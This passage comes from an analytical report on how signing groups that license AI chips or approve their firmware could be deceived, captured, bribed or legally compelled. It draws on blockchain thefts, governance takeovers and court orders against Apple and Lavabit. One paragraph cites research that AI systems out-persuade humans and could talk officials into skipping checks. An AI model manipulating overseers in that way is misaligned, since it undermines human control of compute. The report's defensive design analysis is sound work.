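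The gap between those two rates is even larger for a signing group. If each member of a 5-of-9 group independently has a 2% chance of being deceived, the chance that at least five are deceived is less than one in two million. If each member's chance is 30%, it is about one in ten. An attacker who can prepare for months will presumably choose a message with a success rate closer to 30%.

These rates may not hold for treaty officials. Hospital staff handle many messages while doing other work, whereas an official asked to approve new chip rules would be expecting the request and would have experts to consult. But phishing training teaches people to notice something suspicious, and Bybit's signers saw an expected request with the correct destination on a genuine website, so attentive officials might have signed too.

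*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at a large company. Training shown to employees who had fallen for a simulated phishing message did not make them more resilient, and may have made them more susceptible. But employees who had a button for reporting suspicious messages detected new campaigns quickly and kept reporting throughout the study. A signing group may therefore gain more from acting on a single member's report of a suspicious request than from trying to train every member to spot one.

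Signers may also miss differences when they compare the codes that signing devices display. In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016) asked about a thousand people to compare security codes, some of which had been subtly altered. Participants missed more alterations in codes made of digits and the letters A to F than in codes written as sentences. This is a fairly minor difficulty for officials who compare one code every three months, because they can take their time or have a separate computer do it.

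AI systems may make it easier to talk officials out of following the procedure. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is very different from approving a firmware update against instructions, so the effect would probably not be the same size. The danger is greatest where the rules leave room for judgement, for example if signers may skip a check whenever they believe there is an emergency.

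### What signers of chip rules would need to check

In Petrie and Aarne's design, signers approve new firmware by signing its fingerprint, which typically looks like 64 random digits and letters. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the firmware, but signers can't tell from it what the firmware does.

Officials who sign it are therefore relying on three things:

- The fingerprint on the signing device belongs to the firmware file that their experts examined.
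- The file was made from the source code that the experts read. Programmers write source code, and another program, a compiler, turns it into firmware.
- The source code enforces the rules that the governments agreed.

To check the fingerprint, each government could calculate it on a computer that has no connection to the signing system, and its official could compare the result with the signing device's screen. The limit on shared software applies here too, so in a 5-of-9 group no more than four signers should depend on the same display program.

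Reproducible builds let signers check that a compiled file matches its source code. Compiling the same code on two computers can give slightly different files, because details such as the date get included. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. Nine governments could each compile the new rules and compare their file's fingerprint with the official one. If someone had secretly altered the official file, as happened to Safe's website, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

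There are two drawbacks. The governments might all use the same faulty compiler, and they would all need the source code, which a chipmaker or a rival state might want to keep secret. Inspecting the code at the manufacturer's premises could keep it secret, but the visiting experts would then have to trust the manufacturer's computers.

Reproducible builds also don't show whether the source code is safe. If all nine governments overlook a harmful line, it will be in all nine copies. Finding it takes expert reviewers, preferably several teams working separately, and even they may miss a well-hidden flaw.

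The checks a signer can make depend on the licence design. Petrie's 2024 licence names the chip, so a signer can look it up in a register. But in his off-switch design, the authority signs a random number from a security block, and that number doesn't identify the chip, its owner or its location. An owner could present a number from a smuggled chip as one from a hospital's server, and the signature would unlock the smuggled chip.

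One remedy would be for each chip to sign its requests with a key that the manufacturer had registered. The authority could then link the random number to a known chip, though it would have to trust the register for the chip's owner and location. A firmware update still deserves much more checking than a licence that unlocks one block for half a day.

When signers approve a training run, as Sastry and colleagues describe, they could see the right request and still be deceived by a developer who had lied about the model. No display or reproducible build would reveal the lie. The signers would need evidence about the run itself, such as the zero-knowledge proofs that Sastry and colleagues suggest.

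### Making one refusal count

A k-of-n rule lets an attacker ignore signers who notice a deception. If four members of a 5-of-9 group refuse to sign without warning the others, the remaining five can still approve the update.

Suppose all nine signers review a false request and each independently has an even chance of noticing that it is false. The chance that at least five fail to notice is one in two. If a single objection stops the process until someone has investigated it, the attack succeeds only if all nine fail to notice, and the chance of that is one in 512. The improvement is much smaller if the signers share a source of information, because they are likely to miss the same things.

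The group could therefore give its members a duty to refuse whatever they can't verify and to tell the others why. This duty is hard to carry out because most requests are genuine, so an official who objects will usually delay colleagues for nothing. Signers may also get used to repeating a failed step, as at Radiant. A rule that nobody signs again until someone has explained the failure would keep attackers from exploiting that habit.

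The group could test whether its members follow these rules by occasionally sending them a request with a deliberate error. The test would have to use keys that no real chip accepts, so that a mistaken approval would do no harm. The phishing studies suggest that such tests would be more useful for measuring the problem than for fixing it.

Letting any member stop an approval also creates a risk of lockout, because a hostile government could object to every update. The group might limit each objection to a week, after which k members could proceed, but then an attacker who had deceived k signers could just wait for the objection to expire. The week helps if the objector can use it to convince one of those signers not to proceed.

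### Waiting periods and their cost

Drift had lost its waiting period when it moved its council to a new arrangement, according to QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline*. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) says that sensitive changes will now have a mandatory review window and set off alerts. Signers will use dedicated devices, and Drift has removed the feature that let the attacker hold signed instructions for later. After the theft, a delay at another service, the bridge Wormhole, held up two of the attacker's transfers until late July, although these were a small part of the loss.

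Delays work fairly well on a blockchain because everyone can see a pending change. But an AI chip might receive an update in a private data centre, and if the chip just waited a week before installing it, nobody outside would know to object. The update would need to be public during that week, and the chip would need proof of this, perhaps through something like Buterin's requirement that signatures appear on a blockchain. The chip would also need a reliable clock, which flexHEG devices need anyway to enforce expiry dates.

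Collecting signatures in advance is especially dangerous in a scheme meant to allow a pause. In Buterin's design, if someone persuaded the three bodies to sign several weeks' messages at once, perhaps to cover a holiday, those bodies could not pause the chips during those weeks. Refusing to sign early would prevent this, but a body that then failed to sign on time could cause an accidental lockout.

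The harm done by a waiting period depends on the emergency. If chips need weekly signatures or short licences, the authorities can withhold the next one without waiting, and the chips stop when their current permission expires. But if engineers discover a flaw that lets owners escape the rules, delaying the repair by a week leaves the flaw open for that week. Publishing the repair in the meantime may also show owners how to exploit the flaw.

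The group could let urgent updates skip the delay if more signers approved them, for example eight of nine. Two absent signers could then block an urgent repair, and an attacker would have a strong incentive to fake an emergency. In a safer version, urgent updates could change only the faulty part, never the list of signers, and would expire after two weeks unless the group confirmed them through the slower procedure. A successful deception would then give the attacker two weeks of uncontrolled computing instead of permanent control, though two weeks could be a substantial part of a large training run.

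## Takeover and collusion among validators

If a group's rules let members join, leave or be voted out, an attacker may be able to take over the group and get k approvals by following those rules, without stealing keys or deceiving anyone. The existing signers can also agree to approve something their rules forbid. This is collusion if they do it secretly, while signers who do it openly, usually to stop a thief, call it coordination. Their signatures are equally valid in both cases.

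### Winning control through the rules

Steem, a blockchain for social media, let its coin holders elect 20 main validators, called witnesses. To change the blockchain's rules, 17 witnesses had to agree. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company that had launched Steem. The purchase included a large holding of coins that the company had said it would not vote with. The witnesses feared that Sun would vote with these coins, so they froze them. On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with their customers' coins. Within hours new witnesses had taken all 20 places, and they lifted the freeze. Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their votes, and Binance's chief executive said the company had thought it was approving a routine upgrade.

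The 17-witness requirement gave little protection because of how the elections worked. Each coin holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and every vote carried the full weight of their coins. If one side has 51 coins and the other has 49, each of the first side's 20 candidates gets 51 votes and wins. A chip-licensing group would have the same weakness if a conference of treaty members chose all nine signers by majority vote. Whoever controlled the conference could fill all nine places and so meet the 5-of-9 requirement.

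Briefly held voting power also played a part in the September 2025 attack on Shibarium, a blockchain whose validators regularly send signed summaries of its records to Ethereum. Shib (2025), the project behind the network, says the attacker assigned 4.6 million BONE, the network's staking token, to a validator to get past voting thresholds. The attacker also submitted three false summaries. Journalists reported at the time that the attacker also had most of the validators' signing keys. Shib (2025) doesn't say how many keys were involved, so it is unclear how far the attacker could have got with the tokens alone.

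Shibarium's software stopped when the false summaries didn't match its own records. The team then replaced all the validators' keys and recovered the 4.6 million BONE by changing the program that held them. It also lengthened the delay for withdrawing staked tokens to about 24 hours, 30 times its previous length. People can still vote with borrowed tokens, but the longer delay makes borrowing more expensive and gives the team time to seize the tokens.

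Votes had become very cheap on Neutron, a blockchain that had been winding down since June 2026. In September, an attacker passed a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover", which gave them control of two applications holding about $9.5 million. The attacker reportedly spent $20,199 on the tokens needed to win (Toon, 2026, *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*). *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (Whale Alert, 2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, adds that the attacker staked the tokens 12 minutes before an expedited vote closed. That left opponents almost no time to respond.

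The attacker had gained control of assets worth about 470 times the price of the votes. Neutron's rules didn't keep the price of votes in proportion to the assets they controlled, so votes could become cheap while the applications still held millions. A treaty that gave each member one vote could develop a similar mismatch. A small state with hardly any AI chips might place little value on its vote, while a larger state might offer a great deal for it in money, trade or military protection.

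One partial remedy is to count only votes that people held before a proposal was announced. A treaty could similarly make new members wait, say, a year before their signatures counted. This would prevent sudden takeovers, but a group willing to wait could still gain control.

Low turnout also makes takeovers easier. In *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks years ago*, White describes a low-turnout vote in June 2026 that handed a cryptocurrency project to a new group. In July, wallets under the project's control moved about $8.3 million without explanation. White does not report that anybody bought the vote, and the transfers may have had an innocent purpose. A chip that checks k-of-n signatures is less exposed to low turnout, because it needs k signatures however many members abstain. But turnout may still be low in the body that chooses the signers.

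### Validators who coordinate in public

After the Neutron vote, the attacker moved some of the assets to Cosmos Hub, a related blockchain. Somebody paused Neutron, trapping an estimated $5 million there. Cosmos Hub's validators then halted their blockchain for about 24 hours, although nobody had broken into it. During the halt, they moved the attacker's ATOM coins to a wallet jointly controlled by several companies that run validators.

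White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, puts the transfer at about 1.73 million ATOM, but Whale Alert gives 1.23 million. Toon's figure for the attacker's balance, 1.2 million ATOM worth over $2.2 million, supports the lower number. The lower number also fits the other sums better, because that balance, the $5 million on Neutron, the $1.8 million that the attacker got away with and a pending transfer of $300,000 add up to about $9.3 million, the total of Toon's figures for the two applications.

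Halting a blockchain takes fewer validators than moving somebody's coins. In a 7-of-9 group, three members can halt the chain by refusing to sign, but it takes seven to approve a transfer the owner never signed.

In May 2025, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators froze about $160 million of it by refusing to process transactions from the thieves' addresses. Then, in a public vote, about 90% of the voting power supported an upgrade that moved the frozen coins to a jointly controlled wallet without using the thieves' keys.

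Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, gives emergency powers to a 12-member Security Council, any nine of whom can immediately replace the network's core programs. In April 2026 the council used this power to seize 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from the Kelp theft. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council briefly installed a program that could act as the owner of any address, moved the thief's ether, and restored the old program. Arbitrum's contributors had prepared the transaction, and the council checked it before signing.

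Brooks (2026) reports in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* that the council did this again after the Binance theft, seizing about $30 million. In April, the council had taken two or three days to act (accounts differ on the date), and one member described "countless hours of debates". The second seizure came on 30 October, the day after the theft, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). The council may have been quicker this time because it had already argued over the principle and used the method once.

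The second seizure included 74.6 million ARB, the tokens that Arbitrum's users vote with. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the December vote on releasing these assets needed 150 million votes for a quorum. The Binance thief had therefore held about half a quorum. Because exchanges hold voting tokens for their customers, a thief who robs one can gain voting power as well as money.

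### An emergency brake that can also override the rules

These interventions limited losses. Neutron's attacker kept only about a fifth of the $9.5 million, and Arbitrum's council recovered about a quarter of what Kelp had lost. The signers also acted in public, so anyone could check what they did.

However, the same actions show that signers can override the rules they guard. In a reply to Arbitrum's announcement, Robby Greenfield called the operation well executed but pointed out that nothing limits the council's power to recovering stolen money. Other users asked the council to publish criteria for using it. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith, says the power seems to have been part of Arbitrum's design, though users may not have known about it. It also warns that signers could trace stolen assets to the wrong address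 and take assets from an innocent person.

Reversing a theft can harm bystanders even when the signers identify the right thief. In August 2026, validators on the Cronos blockchain reversed a theft by discarding almost 11,000 blocks of records. The Defiant's *Cronos Restarts Chain by Rolling State Back to Before the Tectonic Exploit* reports that this also erased close to two hours of other users' transactions. The thief had already moved another $6.29 million to Ethereum, where Cronos's validators could not reach it.

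Arbitrum's council let token holders decide whether to release the ether. In May they approved giving it to a relief fund, with 90.96% of votes in favor, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). This division is sensible because the people who act quickly don't also decide who gets the assets. But a council that can replace the core programs could presumably have released the ether itself, so the division depended on the council choosing not to.

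If chips need fresh licences, members of a chip-licensing group can stop them by refusing to sign, without giving anyone this kind of power to rewrite the chips' rules. This would be slower than Arbitrum's council was. A group that signed only firmware updates would have a harder choice, because it would need k signatures to impose an urgent new restriction, and k members who can impose a restriction can usually remove one too.

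Users of a blockchain can also leave if they dislike what the signers have done. After the Steem takeover, many moved to Hive, a copy of the ledger that left out Steemit's holding. In 2016, most of Ethereum's users agreed to reverse the theft of 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO, but some who objected kept using the unaltered ledger as Ethereum Classic. The owners of AI chips couldn't do this, because their chips would still accept only the old group's signatures. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own AI chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing uncontrolled ones. But no state currently has the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips.

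### Why secret collusion is hard to rule out

Investigators have not publicly traced any of the thefts described so far to k independent signers who secretly agreed to steal. The closest case is Steem, where three exchanges voted the same way on the same day, but their votes were public and only the conversations behind them were private.

A lack of known cases is weak evidence that secret collusion is rare, because a colluder's signature looks exactly like an honest one. When Gravity Bridge lost about $5.4 million, Cointelegraph's *Cosmos-based Gravity Bridge halts bridge after reported $5.4M exploit* described a "suspected signing key compromise". The signatures in such a case can't show whether somebody stole the keys or their owners sold them. A colluding signer can also claim to be a victim of theft. Accountable signatures and tracing schemes would identify which keys were used, but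 an investigator would still have to prove what their owners intended.

The absence of known collusion cases would be even weaker evidence that collusion is rare for a chip-licensing group than it is for bridges, because no customer loses money when five officials quietly license a secret data centre.

The theory of bribery explains what might deter signers. A signer who cares only about money will want a bribe larger than their expected loss, which is the cost of exposure multiplied by its probability. Suppose exposure would cost each member of a 5-of-9 group $10 million:

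| Chance of exposure | Smallest bribe per signer | Smallest total for five signers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 million | $25 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $5 million |
| 2% | $200,000 | $1 million |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why records of who signed matter. If the group uses a private threshold signature and keeps poor logs, signers are less likely to be exposed, so each one becomes cheaper to bribe.

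Honest signers also deter bribery by reporting attempts. If each signer has a 20% chance of reporting an attempted bribe, a briber who needs five signers has about a one-in-three chance of approaching all five without being reported. A higher k increases both the risk of being reported and the total bribe, though the bribe may not rise much if several signers answer to one employer who can be bribed instead.

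Many blockchains require validators to put up a deposit, and the network confiscates some of it if they misbehave. This works best against a minority, because if enough validators collude to control the records, they may also be able to block the penalty. A chip-licensing group should therefore leave punishment to somebody other than the signers, such as national courts.

States don't put up deposits, so what might deter them is losing the agreement itself. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that can either cooperate or race to develop AI. They set the value of cooperating at 1 and the value of winning the race at 1.5, and assume a 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. A bloc that breaks the agreement can then expect:

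1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning

This is more than 1 only if its chance of winning is above 74%. The result depends heavily on how much the bloc values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance is enough. A state that had secretly licensed its own data centres for a year might well expect those odds. The model treats each bloc as a single player, but several colluding states would also have to share the gains and trust each other not to confess.

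### When the signers are states

States may have little need for secrecy if the rules let them outvote a rival, for example to throttle a type of chip that few others use. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such a coalition might act over a political dispute or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. The outvoted state would probably call this a capture, but the others could answer that it agreed to the voting rule when it joined.

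Some states might even want a supermajority to have this power, because it could restrain a member that was becoming too dominant. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept it if none of them knew which one the others would eventually want to restrain. The leading AI developers would have a fairly good idea, so they would probably be the hardest to persuade.

Giving each state several votes, held by separate representatives, would do little to break up such coalitions, because each government would have an incentive to make its representatives vote the same way.

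An outvoted state is in a worse position because the group controls its own membership. In a 5-of-9 group whose list any five members can change, a coalition of five can expel the other four and keep control indefinitely. A bloc of four can also take over if enough allies are admitted. It needs one new ally if the threshold stays at five, or two if the threshold rises to remain a majority, since the bloc would then have six of eleven members.

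Each of the main ways to prevent this creates a different difficulty:

| Membership rule | What five of nine members can do to the other four | What happens if members lose their keys or turn hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the list | Outvote them, but not expel them | The group can't replace them, and a fifth loss locks it for good |
| Any five can change the list | Expel them | Five others can replace them |
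| Every member can veto any change to the list | Outvote them, but not expel them without their consent | One member can block every replacement, including its own |

A compromise is to let five of the nine members make routine changes but require more to change the membership list. If expelling or admitting a member required eight members, a coalition of five could not expel its opponents, but two hostile or absent members could prevent the group from replacing a stolen key. If it required seven, the group could still replace the key despite two such members, but seven members could expel the other two.

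The higher threshold works only if it also covers every update that could remove it. If five members can install any firmware, they can install a version that ignores the eight-member rule. Arbitrum's council has this kind of power because it can replace the network's core programs. A chip group would need to let five members adjust only specific settings within fixed limits, and require eight to change the signature-checking code.

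The process for replacing members can go wrong. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Security Council Update* (2025), an audit of the code that changes the membership of Arbitrum's council, found a flaw that could have put the same nominee on the list twice and made the handover fail. If a chip allowed such duplicates, one state could count as two signers. Petrie and Aarne's check skips a second signature from the same signer, but a state could still be listed under two different keys.

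The designers could also try to forbid abusive rules in advance. Aarne and Petrie think this would be technically difficult, partly because nobody has found a precise way to specify that future rules must not favour particular states. A simpler restriction would allow the rules only to become looser over time. A coalition then could not tighten the limits on a rival's chips, but the group also could not add restrictions when it discovered a new danger. The original rules would have to be strict enough to cover unforeseen dangers, and states that expected to lead in AI would be reluctant to accept them.

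## Pressure on signing institutions: courts, governments and threats

A state that can't outvote the other members of a signing group may still be able to order some of them to sign. A regulator usually answers to a minister, and a company has to obey the courts wherever it does business. If the state orders k members to sign, it gets k valid approvals, even if every member objects.

### Orders to sign and orders to hand over a key

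In early 2016 the FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Agents wanted to guess the passcode, but the phone might erase its data after too many wrong guesses. The FBI could not remove this protection itself because iPhones run only software signed by Apple. *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), issued by the US District Court for the Central District of California, required Apple to help, for instance by supplying a signed software file that would work only on that phone. The file would switch off the automatic erasure, let agents enter guesses electronically and remove the delays between guesses.

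Apple refused, calling the software "something we consider too dangerous to create" in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). Prosecutors replied in the US Department of Justice's *Government’s Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, by Apple's own estimate, and that courts had already made telephone companies reprogram their computers for investigators. Apple also feared that foreign governments would demand the same help. The prosecutors answered that any such pressure came from Apple's decision to do business abroad.

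In a footnote, the prosecutors wrote that the FBI could modify the software itself if it had Apple's source code and private signing key. They had not asked for these because they thought Apple would find the request "less palatable", but they offered the handover as an alternative that might save Apple's programmers some work.

A government that forced an institution to hand over its private key could keep licensing every AI chip that accepts that key, whereas a forced licence for one chip soon expires.

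The footnote cited the case of Lavabit, a small e-mail company. *In re* (2014), an opinion by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how a demand about one customer grew into a demand for the company's keys. In June 2013 US investigators got an order to collect data such as when and to whom that customer's messages were sent, but not their contents. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, would not cooperate. He later offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver most of it after 60 days, but the investigators wanted it in real time and would have had no way to check it.

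In July the government obtained a warrant that covered Lavabit's encryption keys. The company had only five pairs of keys for more than 400,000 users, so handing them over could expose everyone's messages. The trial judge thought it reasonable to expect the government not to collect all that data. On 2 August Levison supplied the keys as an 11-page printout in tiny, largely illegible type. Three days later the court imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. After two more days Levison gave up usable keys and closed the company.

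Neither case settled what a US court can demand. The appeal court upheld the penalties against Lavabit, but Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* points out that it did not decide whether the government may seize such keys, because Levison had failed to raise the legal arguments in time. In Apple's case, the US Department of Justice's *Government’s Status Report* (2016) announced on 28 March 2016 that prosecutors had got into the phone without Apple. The US District Court for the Central District of California withdrew its order against Apple the next day in its *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016). JURIST's *DOJ drops case against Apple after unlocking iPhone* (2016) reports that a federal judge in New York had refused a similar request in another case.

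Apple held out for 41 days and Lavabit for 40. That would be long enough for the other members of a chip-licensing group to protect themselves, if they knew about the order. They could renew the key shares without the member under pressure or, on flexHEG devices, remove that member's key from the list.

Apple avoided a ruling because the FBI found another way into the phone. Engineers hope to seal AI chips well enough that there is no other way in. If they succeed, a government that wants to unlock the chips will have more reason to pressure the signers.

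### An order the recipient may not discuss

In January 2025 the British Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, a legal order to maintain the ability to provide data. It was aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's online backups on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read those backups even under a court order. According to Computer Weekly, which cites a tribunal document based on assumed facts, the order went beyond that feature and covered all the data that users stored on iCloud. It reportedly applied to users anywhere in the world.

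Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* describes this as effectively complying with the order, although the details remain secret. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that companies are not allowed to disclose the notices they receive.

The Home Office initially wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). The tribunal refused in April 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* says the new order covers only British users.

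Apple challenged the new order in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal publicly confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expect to hear that part of the case in the first half of 2027.

Secrecy would be a particular problem for a k-of-n group because its members are supposed to warn each other about suspicious requests. Two US lawmakers told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice-president, the attorney general and their staff, but prohibited it from discussing the issue further with Congress. A signer under a similar order might commit a crime by warning the other members.

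The British notice also differs from the FBI's demand because it requires Apple to maintain a capability, not perform a single task. A government could likewise order a signer to keep a spare copy of its key where officials could reach it, possibly years before anyone used the copy. The other members would see no sign of the copy until it was used, and might not notice even then if the group used a private threshold signature.

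### One arrest at Multichain

Multichain was a cryptocurrency bridge that split its signing power among several servers. A customer that later sued said the user agreement promised that no single person could control them. On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took away Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the project as saying that its team then contacted the server operators and found they had lost access. It said all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody on the team could log in.

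Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that the police had also taken Zhaojun's computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases. His family later got into the cloud account using information from his home computer. On 6 and 7 July, somebody moved about $130 million out of the bridge. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, the project attributed this to an unknown party and said that Zhaojun's sister moved another $107 million a few days later to protect it. Police then detained her too.

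Blockworks holds Zhaojun and his sister responsible for the first transfer, but the project's statement does not establish this. Zhaojun had been in custody for more than six weeks by then. His sister had found a login from Kunming, China, but that doesn't identify who logged in.

The Fantom Foundation, which ran a blockchain connected to the bridge and put the total loss at more than $210 million, later sued Multichain in Singapore and won by default in January 2024. In July, in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the High Court of Singapore awarded it about $2.2 million. Multichain had not taken part, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's version of the facts and made no finding about who had controlled the servers. The best evidence that one person controlled them is still Multichain's own statement, which is fairly convincing because it was so damaging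 to the project.

As at Ronin, control was concentrated in one operator, but here an arrest exposed the weakness without any break-in. The arrest locked out the team, and anyone who could get into the same account could move the money. The police may not have wanted the keys. A chip-licensing group should therefore ask each member what would happen if its most important employee suddenly disappeared, even if it doesn't expect anyone to target that person.

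### A refusal that held

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's deputy prime minister, asked for sanctions against Russia in a letter to ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* reports that Ukraine wanted ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains, such as .ru, and to have the security certificates of websites in those domains cancelled. Ukraine also wanted root servers in Russia, which help computers find websites, to be shut down.

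ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused within days. He wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and existed to keep the internet working. *In the News March 23*, a news page of the Canadian political party CPC(M-L), quotes him as adding that globally agreed policies did not allow ICANN to disconnect the domains unilaterally. TechRadar's *ICANN rejects call to remove Russian domains from the Internet* also quotes him as saying that no single actor could shut the internet down.

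These limits made the refusal easier to defend, because Marby could point to rules that predated the war instead of judging between Ukraine and Russia. ICANN also lacked some of the powers that Ukraine wanted it to use. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* suggests that the request rested partly on a misunderstanding of what ICANN could do.

A chip-licensing group could copy part of ICANN's basis for refusal. Its founding treaty could list the only grounds on which members may withhold a licence, so a signer asked to punish a country could reply that it had no authority to do so. But the signer would still have the technical power to withhold the licence, so its refusal would be harder to sustain than ICANN's.

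ICANN could refuse Ukraine's request more easily because its headquarters are in California, where Ukraine had no legal power over it. An order from a US court would have been much harder to refuse. ICANN could also refuse by doing nothing, which left the internet running as before. Under Buterin's weekly scheme, a body that responds to pressure by doing nothing stops every chip in the world.

### Threats against individuals

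Criminals can also put pressure on key holders. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware wallet company Ledger, and his partner, and demanded a cryptocurrency ransom from another co-founder. Police freed both captives. The kidnappers pressured one person by holding others, so a signing group has to consider threats to its officials' families and colleagues as well as to the officials.

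A criminal gang would gain less by threatening treaty officials than by threatening wealthy cryptocurrency investors. Stolen cryptocurrency keeps its value after the victim goes free, but the signing group can let a forced licence expire and refuse to issue another. A hostile government, or a company whose large data centre the group had locked, might still threaten officials to get a few weeks of computing. Officials who sign for a public body are also easy to identify.

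A threshold helps more against threats than against courts. To capture a 5-of-9 group whose members were spread over several countries, kidnappers would have to threaten five officials at roughly the same time, before any of them could raise the alarm. In a group that required unanimity, threatening one official might be enough to cause a lockout.

### Nvidia between two governments

Chipmakers are already under this kind of pressure. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the United States for chips that could report their location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement rejecting kill switches altogether, partly because hackers could use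 them.

US lawmakers were still pressing for location checks on chips in December 2026. Chinese buyers have some reason to worry, since a later rule could require chips to lock whenever they fail a check.

In principle, a k-of-n group could ease this dispute. If a Chinese institution held one of the keys and a licence needed signers from several blocs, the US government could not switch off China's chips on its own.

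The arrangement would work only if the group also controlled the firmware, as it does in flexHEG devices. If only the manufacturer signs the firmware, as in Petrie's 2024 licensing design, a US court could order an American chipmaker to sign a version that ignored the group's licences, much as the FBI wanted Apple to sign a version that ignored wrong passcodes.

### Counting signers by who can compel them

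These cases suggest testing a scheme by counting the signers each government could force to sign. A government that can compel c signers needs only k − c more for a capture. If c is k or more, the threshold against that government is effectively one, because a single decision can produce all k approvals.

The place where a signer has its office is only a starting point. A government may also have power over its parent company, its senior staff or the supplier that runs its signing machine. Consider a hypothetical 5-of-9 group:

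| Signer | Home country | Other governments with power over it |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulator | United States | none |
| Auditing firm | United States | none |
| University laboratory | United States | none |
| AI regulator | United Kingdom | none |
| Auditing firm | United Kingdom | United States, through its parent company |
| AI regulator | Netherlands | United States, through its cloud provider |
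| AI regulator | Japan | none |
| AI regulator | China | none |
| International body | Switzerland | none |

Three signers are based in the United States, which would need two more to reach the threshold of five. It may be able to get them by putting pressure on the British auditor's parent company and the Dutch regulator's cloud provider.

Whether the fifth signer counts depends on how much control the cloud provider has over the signing machine. If it has full control, as Zhaojun's account apparently gave him at Multichain, a US order could force it to sign. If the key is in a security module that only the Dutch regulator can operate, the provider could switch the machine off but not sign with it. The United States could then compel only four approvals, one too few for a capture, but it could still stop five signers from signing, which is enough for a lockout. For each government, the group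 should therefore count separately the signers it could force to sign and those it could stop from signing.

Governments can also work together. In the example, the United States and the United Kingdom have five signers between them even by home country. These are the fewest governments over which a 5-of-9 group would have to spread its signers:

| To withstand | Most signers allowed | Fewest governments needed |
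|---|---|---|
| any one government | 4 under one government | 3 |
| any two acting together | 4 under any two | 5 |
| any three acting together | 4 under any three | 8 |

These figures assume that each signer answers to only one government. The requirement rises so quickly with the number of governments acting together that a nine-member group could hardly withstand a large alliance. To withstand any four governments, it would need every signer in a different country, with no shared parent companies or suppliers.

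### Ways to make compulsion harder

Spreading signers across countries is probably the most useful protection, and the dispute over Apple's backups provides some evidence for it. US complaints seem to have led Britain to limit its order to British users, which is more than Apple had achieved through the tribunal. But the US government was mainly protecting Americans, and the narrower order survived. Signers from rival countries will also protect one another only when it suits their governments.

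A treaty could give signers legal immunity, as the 1946 convention on the United Nations does for the UN's premises and archives. Immunity could stop a host country's courts from ordering an international body to sign. It would do less for a national regulator, which the government could still instruct directly. It might not cover the suppliers that run an international body's machines. A government willing to break the treaty could also still send in the police.

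Apple and ICANN both published their refusals, which would have made it embarrassing to give in quietly later. Signers can't publish a refusal if the order is secret. A partial remedy is to combine Buterin's idea of accepting only published approvals with a waiting period, so that other signers could challenge a secretly compelled approval before it took effect.

Signers could also have a duress procedure, which lets a person under threat appear to cooperate while secretly raising an alarm. A false signature would not fool a careful captor for long, because anyone can check it with the public key. It may be better to prevent any one person from signing alone. If a key works only at an institution's premises, during a scheduled session with several staff present, a kidnapped official can truthfully say they can't use it. A court could still order the institution to hold a session.

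### When an order is legitimate

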